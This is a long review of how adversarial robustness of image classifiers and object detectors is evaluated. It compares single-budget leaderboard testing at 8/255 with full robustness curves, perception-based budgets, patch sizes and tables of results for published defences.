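A tester has limited computing time, and spending all of it at one limit should produce a stronger attack there. The most direct evidence comes from Scionis and colleagues, although they argue for the opposite policy, which is to estimate the whole robustness curve in one go with an ensemble of minimum-norm attacks. They compared the two methods on 13 models that had not been used to design the ensemble, and measured computation in queries, where one query is a forward or backward pass through the model.

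| At the ℓ∞ reference budget, 13 models | AutoAttack | Curve-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per image | 192 to 6,691, depending on the model (mean about 5,100) | up to 12,000 |
| Average robust accuracy (lower means a stronger attack) | 0.2 points lower | 0.2 points higher |
| Models on which it was the stronger attack | 8 | 1 (and 4 ties) |

AutoAttack was therefore slightly stronger at this limit with less than half the queries. The number of queries it uses varies because it drops an image once one attack succeeds. The model that required the fewest queries in the comparison failed on every image, while the one that required the most resisted on 67.8% of them. An image that withstands all four attacks requires at least 8,800 queries under Croce and Hein's settings: 200 for the first APGD run, 1,800 for the nine targeted ones, at least 1,800 for FAB and 5,000 for Square Attack.

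The advantage is small. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images per model, so 0.2 points corresponds to two images. A difference of that size can still matter on a leaderboard where neighbouring entries sometimes differ by less than 0.1 points. They also point out that the comparison somewhat favoured AutoAttack, because they had tuned their ensemble to the whole curve rather than to the reference budget.

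The result was the opposite in ℓ2 and ℓ1, where the ensemble left robust accuracy 1.5 and 0.6 points lower on average than AutoAttack did at the reference budgets. Concentrating on one limit evidently doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Scionis and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ attacks have little room left to improve because that norm has been studied so heavily. AutoAttack remains the better choice for a tester who needs one ℓ∞ figure at 8/255, though the other 6,900 or so queries would also provide an estimate at every other limit.

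### Where the reference values came from

Croce and colleagues say they use thresholds "established in the literature". For CIFAR-10, the custom goes back at least to 2017, when Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. By 2020 it was nearly universal. Of the 28 CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ∞ in Croce and Hein's main results, 25 had a limit of 8/255 and the other three had 0.031. All five ℓ2 models had a limit of 0.5. The ImageNet value had less support in those results, which include only one ImageNet model trained for ℓ∞, at 4/255.

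Croce and colleagues justify the values only by requiring that an image's true label stay the same under every permitted change. This requirement rules out very large limits but does not single out 8/255, since 4/255 or 6/255 would satisfy it at least as well. It may not hold at 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their original label. Scionis and colleagues call the choice of a single limit arbitrary and found that rankings change at other limits.

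Supporters can answer that a standard budget is useful even if it isn't the best possible value, because two laboratories that both test at 8/255 can compare their results. This is a good reason to use the leaderboard to track progress in training methods, but a weak reason to use it to decide which model is safest to deploy. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small ℓp perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in the real world.

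### Customary patch sizes

Croce and colleagues named patches as a possible extension of their benchmark. Researchers working on certified patch defences had meanwhile settled on their own customary patch sizes, which Xiang and colleagues used for PatchCleanser. These sizes are given as percentages of the image, and they look odd because they correspond to whole numbers of pixels.

| Dataset | Share of the image | Nearest square patch |
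|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 0.4% | 2 × 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 5 × 5 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224 pixels) | 1% | 22 × 22 |
| ImageNet | 2% | 32 × 32 |
| ImageNet | 3% | 39 × 39 |

Xiang and colleagues credit these sizes to the first certified patch defence, by Chiang and colleagues, and to three later methods, De-randomized Smoothing, BagCert and PatchGuard. They justify the general setting of one square patch anywhere on the image partly by the comparison it allows with that work. They do not derive the percentages from the size of a real sticker or anything else an attacker might use, so the patch sizes are a convention, much like 8/255. This convention is a little less strict, however, because it involves testing two sizes on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet.

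## The case for testing at every budget

Certified accuracy against patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image gives a rough idea of how quickly a patch defence weakens as the patch grows. Robust accuracy at 8/255 alone doesn't show how quickly a model weakens, since two models that both score 50% there may score 45% and 20% at 10/255. Critics of testing at a single budget argue, in the words of Scionis and colleagues, that "robustness is a function, not a point". On this view, the right description of a model is its robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the attack budget, and a leaderboard with one reference budget records only one point on each curve.

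### From spam filters to image classifiers

The idea of testing across a range of budgets is older than most research on adversarial images. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) compared eight spam filters trained on 10,000 emails. Each filter adds up the weights of the words in a message. The budget was the number of words a spammer could insert or disguise, and the best attack changes the words with the largest weights first. Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well. As the budget grew, their scores fell at very different rates and reached zero at 30 to 50 changed words. One filter with a vocabulary of 20,000 words stayed ahead throughout. A test at almost any single budget would have picked that filter, so this example supports testing under attack more than testing at every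 budget.

Their network security example is more informative because the curves cross. The attacker plants samples in an intrusion detector's training data, and the budget is the share of planted samples. A detector that fitted its training data closely performed slightly better than a smoother one when there was no attack, but worse once the share reached about 1%. The smoother detector barely declined until the share passed 30%. A designer who is sure that attackers cannot reach 1% would still choose the close-fitting detector, and the curves show how much worse it would perform if that assumption were wrong.

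In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call such plots security evaluation curves and apply them to images. One example is the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, which recognises 28 kinds of object. They tested a defence that rejects any image whose internal features lie far from those of the training images. It helped only against small perturbations. With larger ones, the attacked image's features became indistinguishable from those of the class the attacker wanted, so the defence could not detect the attack. Testing only at a small limit would have made the defence look effective.

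By 2019, the curve was part of the standard advice. Carlini and colleagues included it in their checklist for avoiding flaws severe enough to invalidate a paper's claims. They recommend extending the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on every image, as any sound attack must once the limit is large enough.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks against 16 models and plotted accuracy in two ways. The first curve shows accuracy against the budget, with the number of attack steps fixed. The second shows accuracy against the number of steps or queries, with the budget fixed at 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The second curve distinguishes a defence that loses its accuracy after 10 steps from one that keeps it for 100, even if both end at zero.

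The ranking of two adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 depended on the attack limit. The model trained with TRADES was more accurate than the one trained with ordinary PGD at a limit of 0.05 (about 13/255), but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). Dong and colleagues "strongly advise" researchers to make robustness curves their main measure for this reason. The example doesn't fully support such strong advice, because 38/255 is almost five times the limit both models had trained for, and Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 (51/255) makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

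### The curve as a distribution of distances

Göpfert and colleagues introduced the name "robustness curve" in 2019, along with a formal definition. For an image x with correct label y, let D be the local robust radius, which is zero if the model f already mislabels x:

D(x, y) = min { ‖x' − x‖p : f(x') ≠ y }

Robust accuracy at a limit ε is then the probability that a randomly drawn image has a distance greater than ε:

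A(ε) = P( D(x, y) > ε )

Göpfert and colleagues plot the error rate, 1 − A(ε), which is the accuracy curve upside down. Both curves show how the distances from images to the decision boundary are distributed. Suppose a test set has five images with distances of 0, 3, 5, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255. Clean accuracy is 80% because the model mislabels one image before any attack. Robust accuracy is 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and zero from 14/255 onwards. The five distances are enough to work out the accuracy at every limit, whereas the score at 8/255 shows only that two distances are larger than 8/255.

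They also define a margin curve, which counts every image whose label the attacker can change, whether or not that label was correct. This curve starts at zero for every model, whatever its clean accuracy.

A curve measured with real attacks lies on or above the true one, because robust accuracy is only an upper bound.

### How the choice of limit can pick the winner

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) begins with a toy dataset that two classifiers separate perfectly, one with a smooth boundary and the other with a squiggly one. Half of the points lie within ε of the smooth boundary, and the rest are more than 2ε away from it. Every point lies between ε and 2ε from the squiggly boundary. At a limit of ε, the smooth classifier fails on half the points and the squiggly one on none. At 2ε, the smooth classifier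 still fails on half, but the squiggly one fails on all. Either classifier can therefore appear more robust by 50 percentage points, depending on the limit.

They then prove that such reversals can happen any number of times. For any two finite lists of limits with no value in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every limit on the first list and the other has the lower error at every limit on the second. The main text states this for any two disjoint sets, but the proof covers finite ones, which is enough because a tester can only try finitely many limits.

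The proof places data points on a number line. For example, let classifier A win at limits of 2 and 6, and classifier B at 4 and 8. Seven points are enough:

- Four points belong to class 0, two at −11 and two at −15.
- Three points belong to class 1, one at 9 and two at 13.
- A places its boundary at −8 and B places its boundary at 8, so both label all seven points correctly.

The class 0 points lie 3, 3, 7 and 7 from A's boundary, while the class 1 points lie at least 17 from it. With a limit of 8 or less, an attacker can therefore make A fail only on class 0. Likewise, B can fail only on class 1, whose points lie 1, 5 and 5 from B's boundary. Since the two error rates depend on different points, whoever builds the example can separately choose the limits at which each one rises.

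| Limit | Errors of A (out of 7) | Errors of B (out of 7) | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | B |

A longer list of limits only requires more points, so results at three or even ten limits don't logically settle which classifier is better at the limits in between.

A fixed model's robustness cannot rise as the limit grows, so results at the tested limits constrain results at other limits. If model A scores 60% at 4/255 and 50% at 6/255, and model B scores 45% at 4/255, then B cannot overtake A anywhere between those limits. A few well-spaced tests can therefore settle a comparison when the gap is wide, and a tester needs a finer grid only where the scores are close.

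The theorem shows that reversals are possible, but not how common they are. In experiments by Risse and colleagues, the best of four robustly trained CIFAR-10 models at 1/255 was the worst at 8/255. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at a range of ℓ2 limits, 17 moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, however, they saw only one pair of models change order beyond the reference budget. For that norm, the ranking at the reference budget may be a better guide to larger limits than the theorem suggests.

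A curve drawn in one norm doesn't replace a curve in another. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞. Changing the norm stretches each linear classifier's curve by an amount that depends on the classifier's weights, so one curve can stretch past the other. In Scionis and colleagues' rankings of CIFAR-10 models, the model with the best ℓ∞ curve was in the bottom half for each of the other three norms.

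### A bend at the training limit

A curve can also show that designers have tuned a model to one limit. Training for robustness at 0.1 rewards moving the boundary just beyond 0.1 from each image, with little reward for moving it further. If training does only that, the distances cluster just above 0.1, so the curve stays fairly flat up to 0.1 and then drops.

Risse and colleagues looked for such a bend in models that combine adversarial training with a penalty for small margins. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the slope changed at about 0.1, which was the training limit. They describe no such change for their models for CIFAR-10 (trained at 2/255) or German traffic signs (trained at 4/255). They write that the bend "could be a sign of overfitting", and they are right to be cautious. A designer could defend the bend as intended behavior, which is convincing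 if something about the attacker or the task makes 0.1 a real boundary, but much less so if 0.1 is just the customary value. In either case, the model would score well in a test at 0.1 alone.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports a related result. A model trained at a limit of 0.2 stayed substantially robust at larger budgets, while one trained at 0.1 was only moderately robust. The paper concludes that robustness is "highly budget-specific" and does not transfer from one budget to another.

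### Cost, comparison and relevance

Attacking a model separately at ten limits takes ten times as long as attacking it at one, but Carlini and colleagues describe two shortcuts. A single run of a minimum-norm attack provides the whole curve. With an attack that works at a fixed limit, such as PGD, the tester can run a binary search on each image, which takes four runs to find the smallest of 15 limits at which the attack succeeds.

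Scionis and colleagues add a way to stop testing early. More queries can only lower a measured curve, so a tester can reject a new model as soon as its curve falls below that of an established, fully tested one. In their example, 4,000 of the full 12,000 queries per image were enough to reject a model. Even so, Risse and colleagues concede that curves for the best classifiers on large datasets require a lot of computation. That is a reasonable excuse for testing a coarse grid of limits, but hardly for testing only one limit.

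Curves are also harder to compare than single numbers. A model whose curve lies above another's everywhere ranks higher at every budget, but when the curves cross, the better model depends on the budget and a leaderboard can't put them in a single order. Supporters can reply that this reflects a real difference in how the models respond to stronger attacks. When a leaderboard uses only one budget, whoever chose that budget has also decided which of the two models ranks higher.

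Reducing each curve to one number, such as the area under it, loses some of the benefit of testing at every budget. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that the area depends on clean accuracy, so it is an unfair way to compare models whose clean accuracies differ. Scionis and colleagues, who do rank models by area, add that it averages over the whole range and hides where a model is strong. They advise practitioners to consider which part of the curve matters for their use. The person picking a model therefore still has to choose a budget, but can do so after seeing the results.

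The most serious objection is that budgets beyond a defence's own claim are irrelevant. Carlini and colleagues partly agree: if a defence claims to resist ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an attack must stay within that limit to disprove the claim. But they still consider results outside the limit important and useful, because such results can show that a defence is of little use in practice. Dong and colleagues likewise test defences against threats that the designers never mentioned. They say they want a full picture and do not mean to contradict earlier results.

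The objection does not hold below the claimed limit, because a claim of robustness at 8/255 also covers every smaller perturbation. Two models with equal scores at 8/255 can differ widely at 2/255, and a buyer who expects only faint perturbations should know that. Above the claimed limit, the objection gets stronger as the attack budget increases, because a large enough budget lets the attacker change what the picture shows.

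That point varies greatly between datasets. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes and found 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on German traffic signs. Errors become unavoidable at half that distance, which is about 9/255 for the closest pair of traffic signs and about 34/255 for the closest pair in CIFAR-10. Most images are further apart than these pairs, so the curve is still informative just beyond these limits. Because the distances differ so much, a limit that is customary for one dataset may be a poor choice for another.

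### Whether recent papers follow the advice

In 2020, few researchers tested at every budget. Risse and colleagues counted 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine learning conferences: NeurIPS 2019, ICLR 2020 and ICML 2020.

| Distance limits covered | Papers |
|---|---|
| One | 12 |
| Two or more, chosen arbitrarily | 5 |
| An extensive range | 5 |

Three of the last five studied randomised smoothing, a certified defence that produces a safe distance for each image anyway, and a fourth derived a theoretical error bound that depends on the limit. Only one paper measured a full curve experimentally without relying on randomisation. Risse and colleagues attribute the habit to a lack of awareness, but the extra work involved, which they acknowledge, may also be part of the reason.

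More recent practice is mixed. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) follow the advice closely in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*. They scaled each network design to ten sizes, plotted the error rate of every version against a growing PGD budget, and checked the attacks for known failures. They concluded that the larger networks were more robust.

Other papers test a range of budgets only in an appendix. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 throughout its main text and repeats part of the analysis at 8/255 in an appendix. *DRIFT* (2025) proposes a defence for image classifiers and, in an appendix, tests it at five ℓ∞ limits, with accuracy falling from 76.1% at 2/255 to 58.6% at 20/255. The attack in that test does not account for the defence, so the figures are only an upper bound on robustness, as the paper acknowledges.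 The range also stops long before accuracy reaches zero. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* emphasises budgets, but its plots of how attacks progress use a single limit of 0.1 unless otherwise stated.

Benchmarks for attacks have changed more than benchmarks for defences. Cinà and colleagues describe AttackBench, which has compared 102 attacks on nine networks. It scores each attack by how closely its curve follows the lowest curve all the attacks can produce together. RobustBench still ranks defences at one limit per norm.

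## The case for budgets set by real attackers and human perception

A full robustness curve shows how a model performs at every limit, but not which limits matter. Supporters of a third view argue that studying the model can't settle this. In their view, a budget should describe something a real attacker would do and be small enough that the change doesn't alter what the picture shows. Neither the customary 8/255 nor a curve that runs until the model fails is guaranteed to meet both conditions.

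### Which attackers need a small change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives a random test input and may change it by up to ε in some ℓp norm. They then asked which real attackers have to follow these rules.

| What the attacker may submit | Example | What limits the attacker |
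|---|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | No convincing example found | Human eyesight |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match | Viewers must still enjoy the match |
| Any input that looks genuine | Banned visitor in disguise, with guards watching | The disguise must pass for a real face |
| Any input with a certain content | Spam or malware | The advert must be readable, or the program must run |
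| Any input at all | Thief unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition | Only what the thief can physically build |

Only the attacker in the first row resembles an attacker with a small distance limit. A faint change can help other attackers, for example by delaying discovery, but if it fails they can make a more obvious one. People who stream films illegally already crop the picture or film a television screen. The usual motivating example, a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, has the same weakness, since a vandal can put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

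Extending the robustness curve to larger limits doesn't solve this problem. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues by repainting only background pixels, well away from the digit. People could still read every digit, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. These changes were so large in every ℓp norm that a limit wide enough to allow them would also allow images of other digits. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to large ones that keep the label, though it did not in this MNIST test.

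Large visible changes to photographs can also fool models without fooling people. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs with geometric masks laid over them. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level, while the accuracy of several models fell sharply from the easy level onwards.

Gilmer and colleagues object to small limits only as a model of security threats. Goodfellow, a co-author, helped introduce ℓp limits in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and still considers them useful for basic research. The group also exempts some earlier work on spam filters, which limits the number of changes to a message but gives a realistic reason for doing so.

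They also want designers to consider how often attackers appear. If a share p of all inputs comes from attackers, and every error costs the same, a defence reduces the total number of errors only when

p > C / (C + R)

where C is the clean accuracy the defence costs and R is the robust accuracy it adds. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) provides figures for a network that recognises 200 bird species. Ordinary adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy from 73.7% to 34.6%. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.2% to 27.8% at 1/255, and from zero to 4.6% at 8/255. The defence therefore pays off only if attackers supply more than 59% of the inputs at 1/255, or more than 89% at 8/255. An attacker could also submit unaltered bird photographs until one fails, and the defended network gets about two in three of those wrong.

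### When people notice a change

The bird study also tested how well people spot such attacks. Each of 330 participants judged 50 images: ten photographs, each in one clean and four attacked versions. They identified most of the attacked images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255, but did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255. The test made detection fairly easy, because participants had seen an example at 8/255 and knew what to look for. Four in five images were attacked, so a habit of answering "perturbed" would also have raised the detection rate.

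Other researchers put the threshold elsewhere. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks models that read marks on ballots, describes changes of up to 8/255 as imperceptible, those from 16/255 as noticeable and those at 32/255 as easy to detect. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, does not call even 8/255 changes imperceptible. It reports average structural similarity scores of 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, where 1 means the images are identical.

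Whether a change is visible evidently depends on the picture and on how closely someone looks. Visibility is also the wrong limit for most of the attackers in the table, who can make visible changes as long as they preserve the content.

### When the picture no longer fits its label

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether images attacked at 8/255 keep their original content. Their model, then the best available, classified 73.7% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack and got 2,629 wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 gave each of these 2,629 attacked images one of the ten labels and rated their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not.

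In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the wrong class that the model predicted, such as a dog where there had been a horse. The researchers call these images deceptive. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

The highest score a model can reasonably reach depends on which images count as lost:

| What counts as lost | Highest reachable score |
|---|---|
| Only the deceptive images (about 280) | about 97% |
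| All 727 invalid images | 92.7% |
| Every image that the average person got wrong | 90.5% |

The last figure assumes that people would correctly label the 7,371 images that the model got right. It is close to the plateau of about 90% that the researchers' formulas predict for unlimited training, though the agreement may be partly luck. On these figures, the model was 17 to 23 points short of the ceiling instead of 26. Most of its failures were still real errors, since removing the 727 invalid images raised its score only to 79.5%.

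The study was small, and its count of invalid images could be too high or too low. It could be too high because some of those images may have been hard to recognise from the start; the model got 632 of the 2,629 images wrong even without an attack. However, people's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so the attack did make some images harder to recognise. The count could be too low because AutoAttack was searching for changes that fool the model, and nobody searched for changes to the other 7,371 images that would fool people.

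Which images are invalid also depends on the model under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, but a list made for one model may not suit another. Having people check the images for every new entry would make the leaderboard much more expensive to run.

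*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) offers later support. Zhang and colleagues had reported near-zero accuracy for a defence that Fort co-designed. Their code enforced the 8/255 limit within each round of the attack but started each round from the previous one's output, so the changes could add up to 160/255 over 20 rounds. With the limit enforced correctly, Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. Some of the attacks that still succeeded also fooled people. A lecture audience mostly saw a road where there had been a house, and a mountain where there had been sea. The evidence that people were fooled is thin, since it comes from two images and a short list of possible answers, and Fort has a stake in the defence.

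### Robustness to changes that matter

If an attack turns a horse into a convincing dog and the model answers "dog", the benchmark records a failure. Let H(ε) be the share of test images whose true class no change within the limit ε can alter. A model that agreed with people about every recognisable image could score no higher than H(ε). A model whose true robustness is above H(ε) must keep the old label on some images that now show something else. Since H(ε) falls as ε grows, a high score at the upper end of the range of limits can reflect these mistakes.

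Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Their program took a digit, found the closest training image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and used that image as a guide for altering the original within an ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

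| ℓ∞ limit | Digits changed by the program | Digits changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested a defence with a certified accuracy of 87% at a limit of 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, the defence gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it proves only that the model's label stays the same, and doesn't establish whether that label is still right.

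Models trained at larger limits agreed with people less often on the altered digits, and even models trained at limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Such models can still score well on ordinary MNIST because its centred, tidy digits allow shortcuts, such as counting bright pixels. That count is a fairly good sign of an 8 and still works after changes of 0.4, but people don't read digits that way. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem but did not remove it.

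Only MNIST had models robust enough for this experiment. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite Sharif and colleagues, who found that changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. They also point to defences designed to be robust at 32/255. An attacker can blend one class into another at that limit, so high robust accuracy there may be a bad sign.

### Distances within a dataset

Attack limits can be checked without human labellers by measuring the distances between images of different classes. Risse and colleagues did this and concluded that an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 is reasonable for MNIST but impossible for traffic signs. Among traffic signs alone, the distances range from 0.07 to 0.62, so a limit that is too large for one sign may be smaller than necessary for another.

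The human studies show that a limit can pass this check and still be too large. People saw a new digit in about a quarter of the hand-altered MNIST images at 0.3 and in most at 0.4, although both limits are less than half the smallest distance in the dataset. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance is about 69/255, yet Bartoldson and colleagues found deceptive images at 8/255. A dataset holds only a small sample of the pictures people would recognise, so the closest image to a given horse that people would see as a dog is probably not in it. Distances within the data can therefore show that a limit is too large, but not that it is small enough.

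A perfect perceptual budget would need a distance measure that places every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Anyone who had one could label every new picture correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest. Designers can still improve on ℓp norms for a particular purpose.

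### Whether detectors make 8/255 unrealistic

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, criticise the customary limit for a different reason. They call AutoAttack at 8/255 "unrealistically strong" because a simple program can detect the attacked images. Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which measures how much fine and coarse pattern an image contains, and passes the result to a standard classifier trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. The table gives results for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, using the version of the detector that takes only the images as input.

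| Limit | Attacks that fool the network | Attacked images the detector misses | Attacks that do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

None of the attacks in this test was adaptive. Gilmer and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner had already broken many earlier detectors with attacks that took the defender's model into account.

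Going by the table, an attacker with a limit of 8/255 could get past the detector more often by using only 1/255. This would work about 15% of the time instead of 0%, unless a detector trained on strong changes is better at catching faint ones. Two older attacks that look for small changes, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, fooled the network on every image and got past the detector 53% and 43% of the time. The detector's published scores also imply about 23 false alarms for every 300 attacked images it caught at 8/255.

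An undefended network fails at limits so far below 8/255 that an attacker has little need for larger changes. Faint changes usually fail against an adversarially trained model, so the attacker might have to choose between a change too weak to fool the model and one that the detector catches. Lorenz and colleagues did not test a detector together with an adversarially trained model. If the combination worked, that would be a good reason to add a detector to the defence and attack the two together at 8/255, but not to lower the limit.

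### What limits the size of a patch

A patch is visible anyway, so its size depends more on physical circumstances, such as the distance to the camera. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier attack by Thys and colleagues that hid people from a detector using a printed square, 40 cm wide, held in front of the body. Suppose a camera takes square pictures with a 60-degree field of view. At a distance of z metres, the picture spans about 1.15z metres, so the square fills 12% of it at 1 metre, 3% at 2 metres and 0.5% at 5 metres. A certificate for patches of up to 2% of the picture would cover this attack only at distances of about 2.5 metres or more.

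At 5 metres, the square is only about 16 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, too few for much fine detail. But the person holding it also appears smaller, so the square still covers the same fraction of their body. That fraction is the more useful measure of size for a person detector, and clothing can cover most of the body. A sticker on the camera lens isn't limited by the size of the object. Zolfi and colleagues used a translucent one to make a detector miss 42.3% of stop signs.

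Printing restricts a patch's colours more than its size, since a printer can't reproduce every colour value from 0 to 1. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion may have to limit the patch's size, but only if someone is watching. For an attacker who doesn't care about being noticed, the natural upper limit is the size at which the patch hides the object. No classifier can recognise a stop sign that is completely covered, whether by a sticker or a bag.

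MohajerAnsari and colleagues try to keep the patch small instead of fixing its size in advance. Their attack, PatchBandit, starts with a small patch and enlarges it only when progress stalls. Using only the detector's confidence scores, it picks a promising position, tries small random variations of the patch, and shifts the pixels towards the variations that lower the detector's confidence in the object. Against the detector YOLOv5, it had succeeded on 43–50% of images by the time the patch was 80 pixels wide (3.7% of the image), and on 65–70% by 160 pixels (14.8%).

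They then multiply the median number of queries by the median share of the image covered to get a single price.

| Attack on YOLOv5 | Success | Area | Queries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing patch | 77.5% | 8.3% | 49 | 4.08 |
| Fixed at 160 pixels | 71.1% | 14.8% | 6 | 0.89 |
| Fixed at 80 pixels | 48.2% | 3.7% | 20 | 0.74 |

The combined score for patch area and queries ignores the success rate, so the least successful attack looks best. It also assumes that every attacker would accept twice as many queries for half the area. Someone who owns a copy of the detector can make unlimited queries and may care only about area. Someone uploading banned pictures to a website may lose the account after one failed attempt, but can cover any part of the picture that viewers don't need. A tester would have to decide how to weigh queries against area separately for each of these attackers.

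The paper's idea is sounder than its numbers, which seem inconsistent. It gives 49 queries for the growing patch in one table and 1,079 in another, though the success rate and area are the same in both. For a second detector, Faster R-CNN, it reports 89.7% success but a confidence drop of only 0.075, even though an attack counts as successful only if it lowers confidence by at least 0.25.

The physical test was also very small. MohajerAnsari and colleagues printed a patch for a bottle and reported four views from 40 to 54 cm away. YOLOv5 misclassified the bottle as a chair in one view and as a television monitor in another. In the other two, it still detected a bottle but misplaced the bounding box. Results from half a metre away provide little guidance on how large a patch must be to work from across a street.

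## How defences fare as the distance limit grows

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network typically loses four to six points of accuracy each time the ℓ∞ limit rises by 1/255. Training for a larger limit recovers part of that loss but lowers clean accuracy, and some fast training methods fail completely at large limits. The ranking of defences also changes with the limit, although many of the changes are small.

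### Testing one model at several limits

In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with four methods, each at a distance limit of 8/255. They then ran AutoAttack at three limits and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Training method | Clean | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
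|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.8% | 65.2% | 53.3% | 41.6% |
| UDR | 83.9% | 64.9% | 53.8% | 42.8% |
| HR | 84.0% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 42.0% |
| SR-WDRO | 83.3% | 65.8% | 55.1% | 44.1% |

UDR limits how far the training images move on average instead of limiting each image separately. HR gives extra weight to images with a high loss. Liu and colleagues propose SR-WDRO, which does both.

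The standard network loses 20 points of accuracy between clean images and 4/255, and another 24 between 4/255 and 8/255. At its training limit it keeps about half of its clean accuracy. SR-WDRO beats it by 2.4 points at 8/255 but only 0.6 at 4/255, so a test at 4/255 alone would have made the new method look barely worthwhile.

How long a network trains also affects these figures. Under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, the standard network's accuracy peaked at 52.9% and then fell to 45.2% by the end of 200 passes through the training data, a decline called robust overfitting. The AutoAttack results evidently come from the networks at the end of training, so stopping earlier would probably have given higher scores at 8/255.

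In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network with twelve methods at a limit of 8/255, then tested beyond that limit by attacking each version with PGD at limits from 3/255 to 17/255. The table shows six of the twelve methods. The first two train on ten-step attacks, and the other four on one-step attacks, which take less computation.

| Training method | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
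|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 69.1% | 61.2% | 45.9% | 32.6% | 20.1% |
| Ten-step PGD | 70.5% | 63.1% | 45.9% | 30.3% | 17.0% |
| SORA | 69.0% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 28.5% | 14.2% |
| N-FGSM | 69.1% | 61.4% | 44.3% | 27.9% | 14.2% |
| ELLE | 71.4% | 61.9% | 39.7% | 20.1% | 8.0% |
| ATAS | 74.3% | 60.8% | 36.6% | 16.6% | 6.2% |

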